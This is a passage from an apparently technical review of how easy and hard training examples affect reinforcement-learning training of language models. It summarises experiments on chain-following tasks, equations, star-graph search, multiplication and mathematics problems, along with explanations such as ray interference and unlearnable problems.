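With no easy examples, the model never learns the shared step. The best fixed mixture takes longer than a perfectly timed switch, but at most twice as long, whatever a and b are. That slowdown is small compared with an exponential stall. Too many easy examples can slow training much more, as the 90% row shows.

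The illustration leaves out forgetting. After a switch to hard examples only, the model may lose abilities that those examples don't exercise. The illustration also assumes that the trainer knows when to switch. A late switch does fairly little harm, since the trainer could wait four extra units of time before the best fixed mixture caught up, but switching too early could leave the model with hard examples it still can't learn from.

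The formula also assumes that halving the share of hard examples only doubles the time needed to learn from them. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) found that this can fail when a model is too small to learn everything in its training data. The study trained language models on web text mixed with invented biographies and tested how many of the invented facts they had memorized. For a model with 70 million parameters, the training time needed was inversely proportional to the biographies' share as long as that share was above about 40%. Below that, the time grew much faster as the share fell. At a share of 20%, the model had memorized almost nothing even after training on each biography about 3,000 times.

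Gu and colleagues compare this to packing a knapsack. A model with limited capacity lowers its average loss most by storing whatever reduces the loss most per unit of capacity. Rare facts reduce it only a little, so below a certain share of the training data, the best strategy is to store none of them, and longer training doesn't change this. Larger models have room for rarer facts, and in the experiments, doubling the model's size roughly halved the frequency a fact needed to be learned. Gu and colleagues found a similar threshold for a simple reasoning task, calculating the slope of a line through two points.

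If easy and hard examples compete for capacity in this way, too many easy ones could prevent a small model from learning the skills found only in hard ones. This may be one reason easy data hurt in some experiments. But the comparison with web text probably exaggerates the risk for tasks like following arrows. Web text contains an almost unlimited amount to learn, while short chains require only the same step as long ones, so a model that has learned that step needs little extra capacity for them. The risk is greater when easy examples contain many facts or shortcuts that hard ones lack.

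## Experiments in which easier examples made learning possible

The proofs describe simplified networks, and most of them assume exact gradients. Experiments can test whether real training stalls on long chains and whether easier examples restart it. The clearest experiments keep the task, the model and the amount of training fixed, change only the difficulty of the training examples, and test only on hard examples. Nearly all of them use artificial tasks, because these let researchers set the chain length of every example.

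### Small transformers

Wang and colleagues first tested the network from their theorems. With five items, a five-layer version learned 16-round questions from the staged curriculum, and its error on each length fell to zero after the stage for that length. A four-layer version learned eight-round questions from a mixture. These runs mainly check the calculations, since the fixed parts of the network already contain the doubling scheme.

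Their other experiment used a standard transformer with learned embeddings, so nothing in it favoured doubling. Each question began with the number of rounds to apply. The transformer learned the four-round task from 100,000 examples divided evenly between one, two and four rounds. A second transformer, trained only on four-round questions, did not. Four-round questions made up only a third of the mixture, so a shortage of them probably doesn't explain the second transformer's failure. The result shows that easier examples can help even without the special design used in the proof. It doesn't show whether the successful network doubles its reach at each layer, and four rounds is a short chain.

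In experiments on the two-chain task, Ran-Milo and colleagues dropped most of the assumptions behind their theorems. They trained all the parameters of a one-layer transformer with REINFORCE, using sampled rollouts instead of exact gradients. The parameters started at random values of around 0.00000001, so the model began with almost none of the preference for forward steps that the success theorem requires. When all starting positions were equally common in training, the model reached 100% accuracy on chains of 4 and 8 letters and 99.3% on chains of 12. Guessing between the two ends would give 50% accuracy.

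On the 12-letter chains, the model took the direct route in 94.2% of the tests. This is weaker evidence of a preference for short routes than it seems, because the tests allowed only one letter more than the chain's length. A model that took a detour would usually have run out of space before reaching the end.

Ran-Milo and colleagues then removed the hard examples. They trained a model on 12-letter chains with starting letters at most four steps from the end, and tested it with starting letters up to eleven steps away. The model solved every test problem by the direct route, slightly better than the model trained on all distances. Easy examples were enough here because the task has a single rule that applies throughout the chain. The lists of arrows were also equally long in training and testing, so the harder problems required more steps but not longer inputs.

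A third set of runs used chains of five letters and tested only starts at the first letter, four steps from the end. One training set contained only such starts, and the others added starts closer to the end. Accuracy on the four-step test rose as the training set included more of these easier starts, even though each addition left fewer examples that matched the test.

*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* studies training lengths that are far apart. Its small experiments use a clock face with 96 positions and, like its theorems, train only the attention layer. The network learned to solve five-step chains almost perfectly when trained on them alone, but it hardly improved when trained only on 15-step or only on 45-step chains.

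When the training set contained chains of 5, 15 and 45 steps in equal parts, the network learned each length in turn, with fairly short stalls in between. When it contained only chains of 5 and 35 steps, the reward on the 35-step chains stayed near zero throughout. The missing intermediate length is the most likely explanation, because the 35-step chains were shorter than the 45-step ones and made up half of the training set instead of a third. The experiment can't show whether the network would have learned them eventually. The clock-face task also breaks the paper's assumption that the order of the moves matters, though *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* argues that this makes little difference for chains of five steps or more.

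### Equations with a one-bit answer

The same effect appears in language models that already know some arithmetic and can write out their reasoning. Ran-Milo and colleagues gave two such models a shuffled list of equations for 15 variables, each of which is 0 or 1. A typical equation might be x₃ = (x₄ + x₇ + 1) mod 2, where "mod 2" means the remainder after division by two. The list gives the value of at least one variable directly, and the models had to find the value of another.

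A problem's level depends on its longest chain of dependencies. At level 15, this chain runs through all 15 variables, so the model has to work out every one. At level 3, it runs through only three, and most of the equations may be irrelevant. All problems have 15 variables, so an easy problem doesn't look much shorter than a hard one.

Ran-Milo and colleagues trained two models of about three billion parameters each, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with GRPO for 800 updates. Each update used 64 problems with eight rollouts per problem. The reward depended only on the final answer and on whether the model used the requested format. The researchers prompted the models to show their reasoning but did not explain how to solve the equations. They tested the models on 1,000 problems at level 15.

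| Training problems | Qwen, accuracy at level 15 | Llama, accuracy at level 15 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Level 15 only | 52.9% | 50.2% |
| Levels 1 to 15 | 96.2% | 99.3% |
| Levels 1 to 10 | 91.6% | 98.6% |

Qwen's accuracy of 52.9% is close to chance, because each answer is a single bit. Guessing would get about 500 of 1,000 problems right, and anything from 469 to 531 would be unremarkable. Qwen got 529, which is within that range. If a model works out a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its accuracy is (1 + k)/2, so 52.9% corresponds to working out about 6% of the answers, 91.6% to about 83%, and 96.2% to about 92%. Training on hard problems alone therefore produced little or no measurable skill. Ran-Milo and colleagues report that the training curves had levelled off, so a somewhat longer run would probably not have changed this.

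As in the two-chain task, the model often earned the reward on long problems by guessing, so the reward was uninformative. On short problems, a model with some arithmetic ability could often earn the reward by working out the answer.

Only about 7% of the mixture of all levels was at level 15, or roughly 3,600 problems over the whole run, compared with about 51,000 in the hard-only run. Models trained only on levels 1 to 10 did nearly as well as those trained on the full mixture. For these equations, including easy examples mattered much more than including examples as hard as the test.

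#### Is it the variety?

A mixture of 15 levels is also more varied than a single level, and variety could help by itself. To check this, Ran-Milo and colleagues trained Qwen on two sets, each with three levels in equal parts. Accuracy was 96.8% after training on levels 5, 10 and 15, but 52.9% after training on levels 13, 14 and 15, the same as with level 15 alone. The number of levels, the share of the hardest problems and the amount of training were the same, so the easier problems account for the difference.

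Training on only very simple problems was not enough, and the model again failed at level 15. In the two-chain task, by contrast, training on problems with at most four steps was enough to solve problems with eleven. The equations are harder because a variable can depend on two others and the model has to keep track of many values. Qwen succeeded when the hardest training problems were at level 10, but Ran-Milo and colleagues leave the question of how hard they must be to future work.

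They also looked at how the trained model solved the problems, using a version in which the relevant variables form a single chain. Another language model, GPT-5.1, classified 98 of 100 correct solutions as tracing the chain back from the target to a known value and then calculating forward. The model had not been taught this method during the reinforcement learning. But a pretrained model like Qwen may already have been able to use it, in which case the training only made it do so regularly.

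### The edge of competence

Ran-Milo and colleagues repeated the comparison with a 100-million-parameter model and a task from a 2025 study by Zhang, Neubig and Yue. Each example is an arithmetic word problem, and its difficulty is the number of operations it requires. The model had already been trained on 10 billion tokens of worked solutions with two to ten operations. Reinforcement learning then had to extend this skill to problems with 20 operations, using only the final answers.

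| Operations in the training problems | Share of 20-operation problems solved within 128 attempts |
| --- | --- |
| 20 only | 43.15% |
| 10 to 20 | 84.77% |
| 10 to 17 | 78.68% |
| 17, 18, 19 and 20 | 48.22% |
| 10, 13, 17 and 20 | 80.20% |

The pattern is the same as with the equations, but these percentages are pass@128 scores, which count a problem as solved if at least one of 128 attempts is right. A model with only a 1% chance of solving each problem on any one attempt would score about 72%. The mixture made correct solutions much easier to find, but the table doesn't show that the model became reliable. The test set also had only 197 problems, of which the model solved 85 after training on hard problems alone and 167 after training on the full mixture.

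Here too, "easy" is relative to the model's earlier training. The easiest problems in the mixtures have ten operations, the most that the model had seen in that training. The mixtures contain no problems with two or three operations and don't need any, because the model can already solve those. It lacks practice on problems with between ten and twenty operations.

This agrees with what Zhang, Neubig and Yue found. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* reports that, in their experiments, reinforcement learning improved reasoning most when the problems were just beyond what the model could already do, at its "edge of competence". At other difficulties, progress levelled off early. They recommend choosing problems near that edge. They always trained on problems either harder or easier than the test problems, so they could not check, as Ran-Milo and colleagues do,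 whether an easier training set works better than one that matches the test.

Throughout training, a broad mixture contains some problems near the limit of what the model can solve, so nobody has to find that limit. But the trainer also uses computing time on problems that are too easy or still too hard.

### A task that the model never solves

With one-bit answers, the model always gets some reward, but Prakash and Buvanesh studied a case in which it gets none. The model has to search a star-shaped graph, in which several separate paths lead out from a central node. The question lists all the links and names the centre and the last node of one path. The model gets a reward only if it writes out the whole path between them correctly. The graph has the same shape as the one that Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues had a transformer memorise, but here it is given in the question, so the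 model can't learn it in advance.

The links at the centre don't show which branch leads to the named node. A model can follow one branch to its end, go back if the last node is wrong, and try another. Each target graph had 90 links, in ten branches of ten nodes, counting the centre as part of each branch. The model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, solved none of these graphs during training, which ran for up to 1,000 updates.

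#### Four algorithms without a signal

Prakash and Buvanesh tried four training algorithms on these graphs, three of them designed for rare rewards, and all four ended with a success rate of zero.

Dr. GRPO is a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. None of the five rollouts per question succeeded, so every advantage was zero and this failure was expected.

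VinePPO is designed to solve credit assignment by giving each step its own advantage. The model completes the solution several times from just before the step and several times from just after it, and the advantage is the difference between the two success rates. A good step should raise the success rate, but if every completion from both points fails, the advantage is zero.

Rewarding Progress uses the same idea but has another model, called the prover, complete the rollouts. The prover has to be neither too weak nor too strong, because if it succeeds from anywhere, its success rate doesn't distinguish good steps from bad ones. Prakash and Buvanesh tried two provers that could solve about 65% and 85% of the target graphs on their own. These gave a non-zero advantage for about 50% and 60% of the steps, respectively. The model in training now had a signal, but its success rate stayed at zero,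 and many of its answers turned into endless repetitions of characters or words. Prakash and Buvanesh think that the provers worked too differently from this model for their completions to provide a useful signal.

Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning rewards a model for getting at least one of N attempts right, which should encourage it to try different things. But when nearly every attempt fails, the method pushes the model strongly away from its failed answers without giving it a right answer to move towards. The model again ended up repeating itself. A stronger penalty for drifting away from the base model prevented this, but led to no successes.

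Mistakes in the code might explain such failures, especially since Prakash and Buvanesh had to write several of the programs themselves. To check this, they ran the four algorithms on graphs with three branches of three nodes, which the base model could solve about 20% of the time. At that rate, about two thirds of groups of five rollouts contain at least one success. All four algorithms learned this task, and VinePPO needed fewer updates than Dr. GRPO. On the large graphs, they also gave the two algorithms with step-by-step advantages about five times as much training time, since each update took about five times as long.

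#### Smaller graphs as easy examples

Prakash and Buvanesh kept Dr. GRPO unchanged but mixed the target graphs with an equal number of graphs that had five branches of five nodes. The model then learned to solve about 85% of the target graphs.

Training on the smaller graphs alone led to about 65% on the target graphs. Most of the improvement therefore came from a search method that carried over to the large graphs without any practice on them. The rest, about 20 percentage points, probably came from the rewards the model began to earn on the large graphs once it could solve some of them. A trainer would lose roughly that much here by leaving out the hard examples entirely.

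Two other sets of easy graphs did not help, although the model learned to solve both. The table shows the results when Prakash and Buvanesh combined each set with the target graphs.

| Easier graphs in the mixture | Links per easier graph | What the model learned to do | Did it learn the target graphs? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 branches of 5 nodes | 20 | Probably to search branch by branch | Yes |
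| 2 branches of 5 nodes | 8 | Try two branches, then answer | No |
| 5 branches of 2 nodes | 5 | Look up a single link | No |
| All three sets | – | – | Yes |

With either unhelpful set, the average training reward rose to about 0.5 and stayed there, because the model solved the easy half of the mixture but not the hard half. Its written reasoning shows that it tried only two branches on graphs with ten. On a graph with two branches, trying both is a complete search, so the model never earned more reward there by looking for a third. Trying two of ten branches should still find the right one a fifth of the time, so the model probably also made mistakes along the longer paths.

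A branch of two nodes consists of the centre and one neighbour. The question names both, so answering it requires no search. After training on such graphs, the model showed no sign of backtracking from a wrong branch on the larger graphs.

A low number of steps is not enough to make an example useful. To solve the target graphs, the model must both follow a path over several links and choose among several branches. The graphs with two branches have paths as long as those in the successful set but too few branches to require the same choice, while the graphs with two-node paths have as many branches as that set but no long path to follow. Only the five-by-five graphs require both parts of the search and are small enough for the model to succeed sometimes.

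#### Choosing the difficulty

Prakash and Buvanesh conclude that an easy example helps only if the model can solve it at least occasionally and the behaviour that earns the reward is useful on the hard task. A trainer can easily check by sampling whether the model ever solves the example. It is much harder to judge in advance whether the behaviour will be useful, since the trainer may not notice a shortcut until the model has learned it.

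They therefore advise including all the easier examples available rather than choosing among them. They tested this with equal parts of the three easier sets and the target graphs. The model learned all four parts, and the training reward reached 1.0. The two unhelpful sets did no lasting harm, even though they made up half of the data and reduced the share of target graphs to a quarter.

A large collection of easy examples would presumably fail if they all allowed the same shortcut, as each unhelpful set did by itself. This experiment could not reveal that limit to the advice, because its mixture included a set that was known to work. The results also come from one model and one kind of graph. Prakash and Buvanesh suggest that the model learns whole sequences of actions from the easier graphs, such as following a branch to its end and returning. It can then search by combining a few of these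 sequences instead of choosing every word separately, which makes it much more likely to succeed by chance on a large graph.

In an earlier account of the work, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) mention that, besides easier examples, supervised training on a stronger model's successful solutions helped. They excluded this method from the comparison, partly because it ties the later reinforcement learning to the style of those solutions. It also requires a stronger model that can already do the task.

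### Multiplication with and without gaps

The star-graph experiments don't show how closely spaced in difficulty the easier examples need to be. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* tests this with language models that multiply two N-digit numbers. The reward is 1 for the exact product and 0 otherwise, so a guess is very unlikely to be rewarded. Training runs for 1,000 GRPO updates, with eight rollouts per problem.

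In runs that each used numbers of a single length, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct learned to multiply three-digit or four-digit numbers with over 90% accuracy within 100 updates. When it trained only on five-digit numbers, its accuracy stayed at zero for the whole run. A larger model, Qwen3-4B-Base, learned from four-, five- or six-digit numbers and generalized to numbers of up to nine digits.

The paper then trained each model on two mixtures, one with small gaps between the lengths and one with large gaps:

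| Model | Digits, small gaps | Digits, large gaps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 3, 6, 9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 4, 6, 10 | 4, 10, 18 |

In mixtures with small gaps between lengths, accuracy on each length began to improve soon after accuracy on the previous one, and the models made clear progress even on the longest. With large gaps, each improvement came only after a long delay, and accuracy on the longest length stayed at zero throughout training. In both cases, the models learned shorter lengths before longer ones, which acted as an implicit curriculum.

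The comparison is fairer for the smaller model, since both of its mixtures end at nine digits. The mixture with large gaps contained a greater share of nine-digit problems, a third instead of a seventh, and the model still learned nothing from them. The larger model's mixtures end at 10 and 18 digits, so it may have failed on the longest problems in the second mixture because they are much harder, not because of the gap.

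The difference in digits also understates how much more work the longer problems take. Multiplying two N-digit numbers by the school method takes N² single-digit products, so going from three digits to six quadruples the work, and going from four to ten increases it more than sixfold. By this measure, the work grew by factors of about 2.3 and 2.8 from one length to the next in the larger model's successful mixture, and by no more than 1.8 in the smaller model's. These ratios don't establish how large a gap is too large, but they suggest that problems with similar numbers of digits may take very different numbers of steps.

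### Chained word problems

A task may not have ready-made easier and harder versions. Motwani and colleagues create harder problems by chaining existing word problems together, and a program can check the final answer without anyone writing a new solution.

They trained Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct in five stages, first on single problems, then on chains of two, and so on up to five, with 200 problems and 200 updates per stage. They compared this with other ways of using the same amount of compute. The table gives accuracy on new chains of each length.

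| Training | 1 problem | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 6.7% | 3.6% |
| Single problems only | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Chains of five only | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| One to five, in stages | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 18.8% | 9.8% |

Training on only the easiest or only the hardest problems was not enough. Training on single problems hardly changed accuracy on longer chains, which supports the idea that longer chains require a separate skill. Training on chains of five improved accuracy on chains of two, but accuracy on chains of five fell from 3.6% to 1.5%. Reward was rare in this case but not absent, since at a success rate of 3.6%, about a quarter of groups of eight rollouts would contain a success if all chains were equally hard.

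The staged curriculum nearly tripled accuracy on chains of length four and five. Each stage also prepared the model for the next. For example, after training on chains of up to three, the model solved 15.6% of chains of length four, compared with 6.7% before any training, so the fourth stage could start with more than twice as many successes. These results support introducing the lengths in stages rather than mixing them, because training on a uniform mixture of the five lengths left the model worse than before training.

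Motwani and colleagues also tested whether the model had learned anything new or had only become more likely to produce solutions it could already find. They gave it 128 attempts at each chain of six, seven or eight problems, all longer than any in its training. It solved more of them than either the untrained model or the model trained on single problems. This suggests that it had learned something new, although the untrained model might have found some of the same solutions with thousands of attempts.

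The improvement partly carried over to other tasks. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for school students, average accuracy rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, compared with 6.9% after ordinary training on single problems. On a set of logic problems, it rose from 22.9% to 47.1%, while ordinary training reduced it to 12.4%. On geometry problems, it fell slightly, from 3.7% to 2.6%. The gains are encouraging because all the training problems were at primary-school level. However, the year's two AIME exams have only 30 questions in total, so the AIME gain amounts to fewer than two extra correct answers.

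Long problems often cost more to obtain than short ones, so Motwani and colleagues also varied how many examples each stage contained while keeping the total the same. They trained each stage until accuracy stopped improving. Using moderately more short chains and fewer long ones gave about the same final accuracy as using equal numbers, but the model had to process more text in training, which took more computation.

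### Changing the length and nothing else

Each word problem added to a chain brings a new story and calculation as well as extra length. In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the effect of length. They studied language models that act as agents, taking one action after another in an environment. The tasks had the same rules and required the same kind of reasoning, and differed only in how many actions the agent needed to reach the goal. Increasing this number alone made training highly unstable. Kim and colleagues attribute this to two causes: the agent rarely comes across a successful sequence of actions, and when it does, the reward doesn't show which actions mattered.

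The remedy in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* is to reduce the number of decisions the agent must make. The tasks include Sudoku, web navigation and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides cars out of the way. One method lets the agent use larger actions that each combine several steps, and another divides the goal into subgoals. Both made training more stable and improved the results. Agents trained on shorter tasks could often handle longer ones without further training, as in the two-chain experiment.

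Like easy examples, larger actions bring the reward closer to each decision. Their advantage is that the agent can practise on the real task from the start. But someone has to know which steps to group into one action, and a subgoal helps only if a program can check whether the agent has reached it. Adding shorter tasks requires less knowledge of the solution, provided that they call for the same decisions as the long ones.

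## Experiments in which easier examples failed or did harm

The best-documented case of easy examples doing harm comes from competition mathematics. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) found in *POPE* that adding easy problems sped up a model's early progress on hard ones but left it solving fewer of them in the end. In tasks that use arrows, equations or star graphs, researchers can build short problems that require the same decisions as long ones, but nobody can guarantee this in competition mathematics.

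### Hard mathematics problems

Qu and colleagues collected 256 problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a four-billion-parameter model, had failed in all 128 attempts. They trained the model on these with GRPO, and in other runs mixed in 256 or about 1,000 easy problems. The easy problems were ones the model already solved about 30% of the time, and did not necessarily take few steps. The table gives success rates after training, including those on the 2025 AIME and HMMT, two competitions for school students.

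| Training problems | Hard set, one attempt | Hard set, within 16 attempts | AIME, one attempt | HMMT, one attempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% | 29.1% |
| 256 hard | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% | 31.0% |
| 256 hard, 256 easy | 8.2% | 23.8% | 57.2% | 37.2% |
| 256 hard, 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 25.1% | 61.9% | 37.0% |

With easy problems in the mixture, the score on the hard set rose faster at first but then levelled off, while the hard-only run kept improving. When the added problems were even easier, so that the model solved about 60% of them, it solved even fewer hard problems.

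The hard-set scores come from the same 256 problems the model trained on, so the hard-only run may owe part of its lead to memorised answers. The easy examples clearly helped on the competition problems, but those are close in difficulty to the easy set, as Qu and colleagues point out. They did not test whether the mixture would also beat hard-only training on new problems as hard as the 256, and this gain doesn't show that it would.

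The mixed runs also gave the model less practice on hard problems. If all runs had the same number of updates, each hard problem came up half as often in the equal mixture and about a fifth as often with 1,000 easy problems. Less practice should slow progress, but it doesn't obviously explain why progress stopped. It also doesn't fit well with a later result in the same work, where the 1,000 easy problems did very little harm once the model received hints on the hard ones.

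### Ray interference

Qu and colleagues attribute the plateau to ray interference, which *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) had described in simpler reinforcement learning systems. It requires both that improving on one problem makes the model worse at another and that the model learns more slowly from problems it rarely solves.

Their smallest example has two situations and two actions, A and B. Action A earns the reward in situation 1 and action B earns it in situation 2. The model has one parameter for each situation and one shared parameter that favours A over B in both. Let J₁ and J₂ be the probabilities of the right action, and let g₁ = J₁(1 − J₁) and g₂ = J₂(1 − J₂). If training follows the exact gradient of the total reward, J₁ changes at the rate

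g₁ (2g₁ − g₂)

The first term in the bracket comes from the rewards in situation 1. The second is the damage from updates for situation 2, which push the shared parameter towards B. So J₁ falls whenever g₂ is more than twice g₁.

Suppose the model starts with J₁ = 5% and J₂ = 30%. Then g₁ is 0.0475 and g₂ is 0.21, so J₁ falls, even though every right action in situation 1 still earns a reward. As J₁ falls, g₁ shrinks, and situation 1 has even less influence on the next update. J₁ recovers only once the model has nearly mastered situation 2, because g₂ then approaches zero. In a numerical solution of the equations, J₁ drops to about 1% and takes roughly 110 units of time to reach 50%, compared with about 12 if the model trains on situation 1 alone.

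Supervised learning on the same example has no such plateau. Its gradient depends on 1 − J instead of J(1 − J), so a low score produces a strong signal. With the same starting values, the bracket becomes 2 × 0.95 − 0.7 = 1.2, and J₁ rises from the start. Giving each situation its own parameters also removes the problem. With eight situations, Schaul and colleagues observed a series of plateaus, each exponentially longer than the one before. They warn that curricula which favour whatever the model has recently improved on make this worse, because they give the leading situation even more training.

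The same reasoning applies to any mixture of easy and hard problems. If training follows the sum of the two gradients, the reward on the hard problems changes at the rate

(size of the hard gradient)² + (hard gradient · easy gradient)

where the dot stands for the inner product, which is positive if the two gradients point in broadly similar directions and negative if they conflict. When the model almost never solves the hard problems, the first term is negligible and the sign of the second decides what happens. In the toy model with a single shared parameter, the gradients always agree, so easy examples rescue the hard ones. In the example with two situations, they always conflict.

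To look for ray interference in a language model, Qu and colleagues trained on one hard problem, either alone or with one easy problem. With the hard problem alone, the reward stayed at zero until the model happened to solve it, and then rose quickly. Adding an unrelated easy problem made learning the hard one much slower. They describe the effect of a related easy problem inconsistently, in one place as a slight speed-up and in another as a slowdown compared with the hard problem alone. The two easy problems were equally difficult for the base model, so relatedness probably mattered. But Qu and colleagues judged relatedness by how similar the problems' texts were, whereas the theory concerns the angle between gradients. Ray interference is therefore a plausible explanation of the plateau, but nobody has yet measured it directly.

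#### Large gradients from nearly finished tasks

In both the toy model and Schaul and colleagues' example, an easy problem's gradient disappears once the model has learned it, so the problem stops competing with harder ones. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, found that the gradient doesn't always disappear. They trained language models with GRPO on equal parts of basic arithmetic and two sets of harder mathematics problems. In a model with seven billion parameters, the gradient from arithmetic was up to about 5.7 times as large as those from the harder sets (33 times when squared). Yet in the second half of training, reward improved least on arithmetic.

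They then tried drawing more examples from the tasks with larger gradients. If a large gradient meant that the model had much to learn, this should have raised the average score. The seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy on arithmetic rose from 99.2% to 99.6%, but its accuracy on the hardest set fell from 41.4% to 34.2%. For two smaller models, the average hardly changed. Neither the rewards nor the advantages nor the length of the answers explained the size of the gradients.

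A large gradient from arithmetic harms the other tasks only if it points in a conflicting direction or forces the trainer to lower the learning rate for all tasks. The experiment shows an imbalance that could do harm, but Wu and colleagues did not report a run without arithmetic, so we don't know how much harm it did.

### Fading out the easy examples

If easy examples help early in training but do harm later, they can be phased out. Parashar, Gui and colleagues (2025) recommend this in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning* and call their method E2H Reasoner. They divided three kinds of problem into trivial, easy, medium and hard levels. In Blocksworld, the model plans how to rearrange stacks of blocks, and the level depends on the length of the plan. In Countdown, it combines given numbers to reach a target, and the level depends on the number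 of operations. The third kind is MATH, a set of competition problems with difficulty labels.

They compared a fixed mixture with several schedules. The traditional curriculum trains on one level at a time. The cosine schedule starts with half of the examples trivial and none hard, and gradually reverses these shares. The Gaussian schedule moves a point from trivial (0) to hard (3). After a fraction t of training, the point is at 3t^β. Levels closer to the point get more examples, following a bell curve of width σ. With a small β, the point moves away from the trivial level quickly. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on hard problems.

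| Training | Blocksworld | Countdown | MATH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard level only | 0% | 18.1% | 38.2% |
| Fixed mixture | 21.1% or 26.3% | 18.1% | 46.3% |
| One level at a time | 5.8% | 31.5% | 46.7% |
| Cosine | 0% | 15.8% | 47.6% |
| Gaussian, β = 0.25, σ = 0.75 | 32.9% | 18.9% | 47.9% |
| Gaussian, β = 0.5, σ = 0.5 | 10.5% | 41.0% | 48.7% |
| Gaussian, β = 0.75, σ = 0.25 | 2.0% | 17.1% | 46.7% |

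(Parashar and colleagues give two different figures for the fixed mixture on Blocksworld.)

On Blocksworld, accuracy seems to depend on how early the schedule introduces hard problems. A quarter of the way through training, the cosine schedule draws about 43% of its examples from the trivial level and 7% from the hard level, while the most successful Gaussian schedule draws about 1% from the trivial level and 27% from the hard level. In the three Gaussian schedules, hard problems become the most common after about 48%, 69% and 78% of training, and accuracy falls in the same order. On Countdown, however, the middle schedule is by far the best.

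Parashar and colleagues explain the failures as overfitting. Trivial problems reward short answers and simple patterns that don't work on harder problems, and a model that sees too many trivial problems learns to rely on them. The Countdown results fit this explanation: a fixed mixture of the other three levels gave 21.2% on hard problems, and adding the trivial level reduced this to 18.1%. But on Blocksworld the model solved no hard problems unless the mixture included the trivial level, so leaving out trivial problems from the start isn't a general solution.

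The paper's conclusion that fading out easier examples is essential goes further than its table supports. On Blocksworld, four of the five schedules did worse than the fixed mixture they were meant to improve on. The main result for the Gaussian schedule uses the best of three settings for each task, while the fixed mixture had no settings to choose from. The clearest evidence for fading comes from another model, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. After training on a fixed mixture of MATH problems, it solved 22.0% of the hard ones, slightly fewer than the 24.1% before training. With the cosine schedule, it solved 34.3%.

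They also prove that a curriculum needs fewer samples than direct training under certain conditions. The proof assumes that direct training needs some multiple of the samples used in the curriculum's last stage, so it can't explain when easier examples reduce the number of samples needed to learn the hard task.

### Problems that stay unlearned

A model may never improve on many hard problems, even when its training mixture includes plenty of easy ones. In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) studied mathematics problems that a model solved less than 10% of the time before training. They called a problem unlearnable if the model produced at least one right answer to it during training but still solved it less than 10% of the time once validation performance had levelled off. To reduce noise, they counted a problem as learned or unlearnable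 only if three separate runs gave the same result.

| Model | No right answer in at least one run | Learned | Unlearnable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 23.5% | 25.6% | 30.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 37.7% | 31.6% | 21.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 47.2% | 14.2% | 16.7% |

A shortage of successes does not explain the unlearnable problems. Chen and colleagues arranged for every hard problem to have exactly one correct rollout in each group of eight, reusing earlier successes where necessary, and the gap between learned and unlearnable problems remained. It also remained with groups of 64 rollouts, with looser limits on the size of updates, and with supervised training on correct answers written by a larger model.

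The gradients from right answers to different easy problems pointed in similar directions, often with a cosine similarity above 0.7 (where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Gradients for unlearnable problems were not very similar to each other or to those for any other group, so learning the rest of the training set did little to help the model solve them.

The model also often reached the right answers to these problems through bad reasoning. In one example, which asked for the volume of a region, it drew a square with the wrong corners, calculated an area of 256, multiplied this by one eighth for no good reason and got 32, which happens to be correct. This resembles the uninformative rewards in the two-chain task. The reward varies, so GRPO produces an update, but the update strengthens steps that don't solve the problem in general.

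Chen and colleagues then had GPT-5 write problems similar to the unlearnable ones and split the unlearnable ones into simpler subproblems. The small model learned the subproblems even more easily than the ordinary learnable problems, but hardly improved on the originals. This is the study's most direct failure of easier examples, because the new problems were designed to teach the missing skills. A two-stage curriculum, which added the unlearnable problems only after the model had learned the others, did not help either.

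These problems may still be learnable. The three models are small, and a problem counts as unlearnable only if training on it has already failed. More training before the reinforcement learning may help. Llama models trained on 20 billion additional tokens of other data had more similar gradients on hard problems, but Chen and colleagues did not test whether those models then learned the unlearnable ones.

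### Supervised training across difficulty levels

Transfer between difficulty levels can also be weak when there is no reward to go missing. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, ranked the questions in six standard test sets by how thousands of language models had done on them. They used a formula from educational testing, in which the chance of a right answer is

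1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

and estimated the ability of every model and the difficulty of every question together. They then sorted each test set into ten levels, fine-tuned models on one level at a time with supervised learning, and tested them on the other nine.

Training on questions of one difficulty level helped most on neighbouring levels. As the gap grew, the benefit shrank, and accuracy sometimes fell below that of the original model. This happened whether the training questions were easier or harder than the test questions. The pattern was similar in seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

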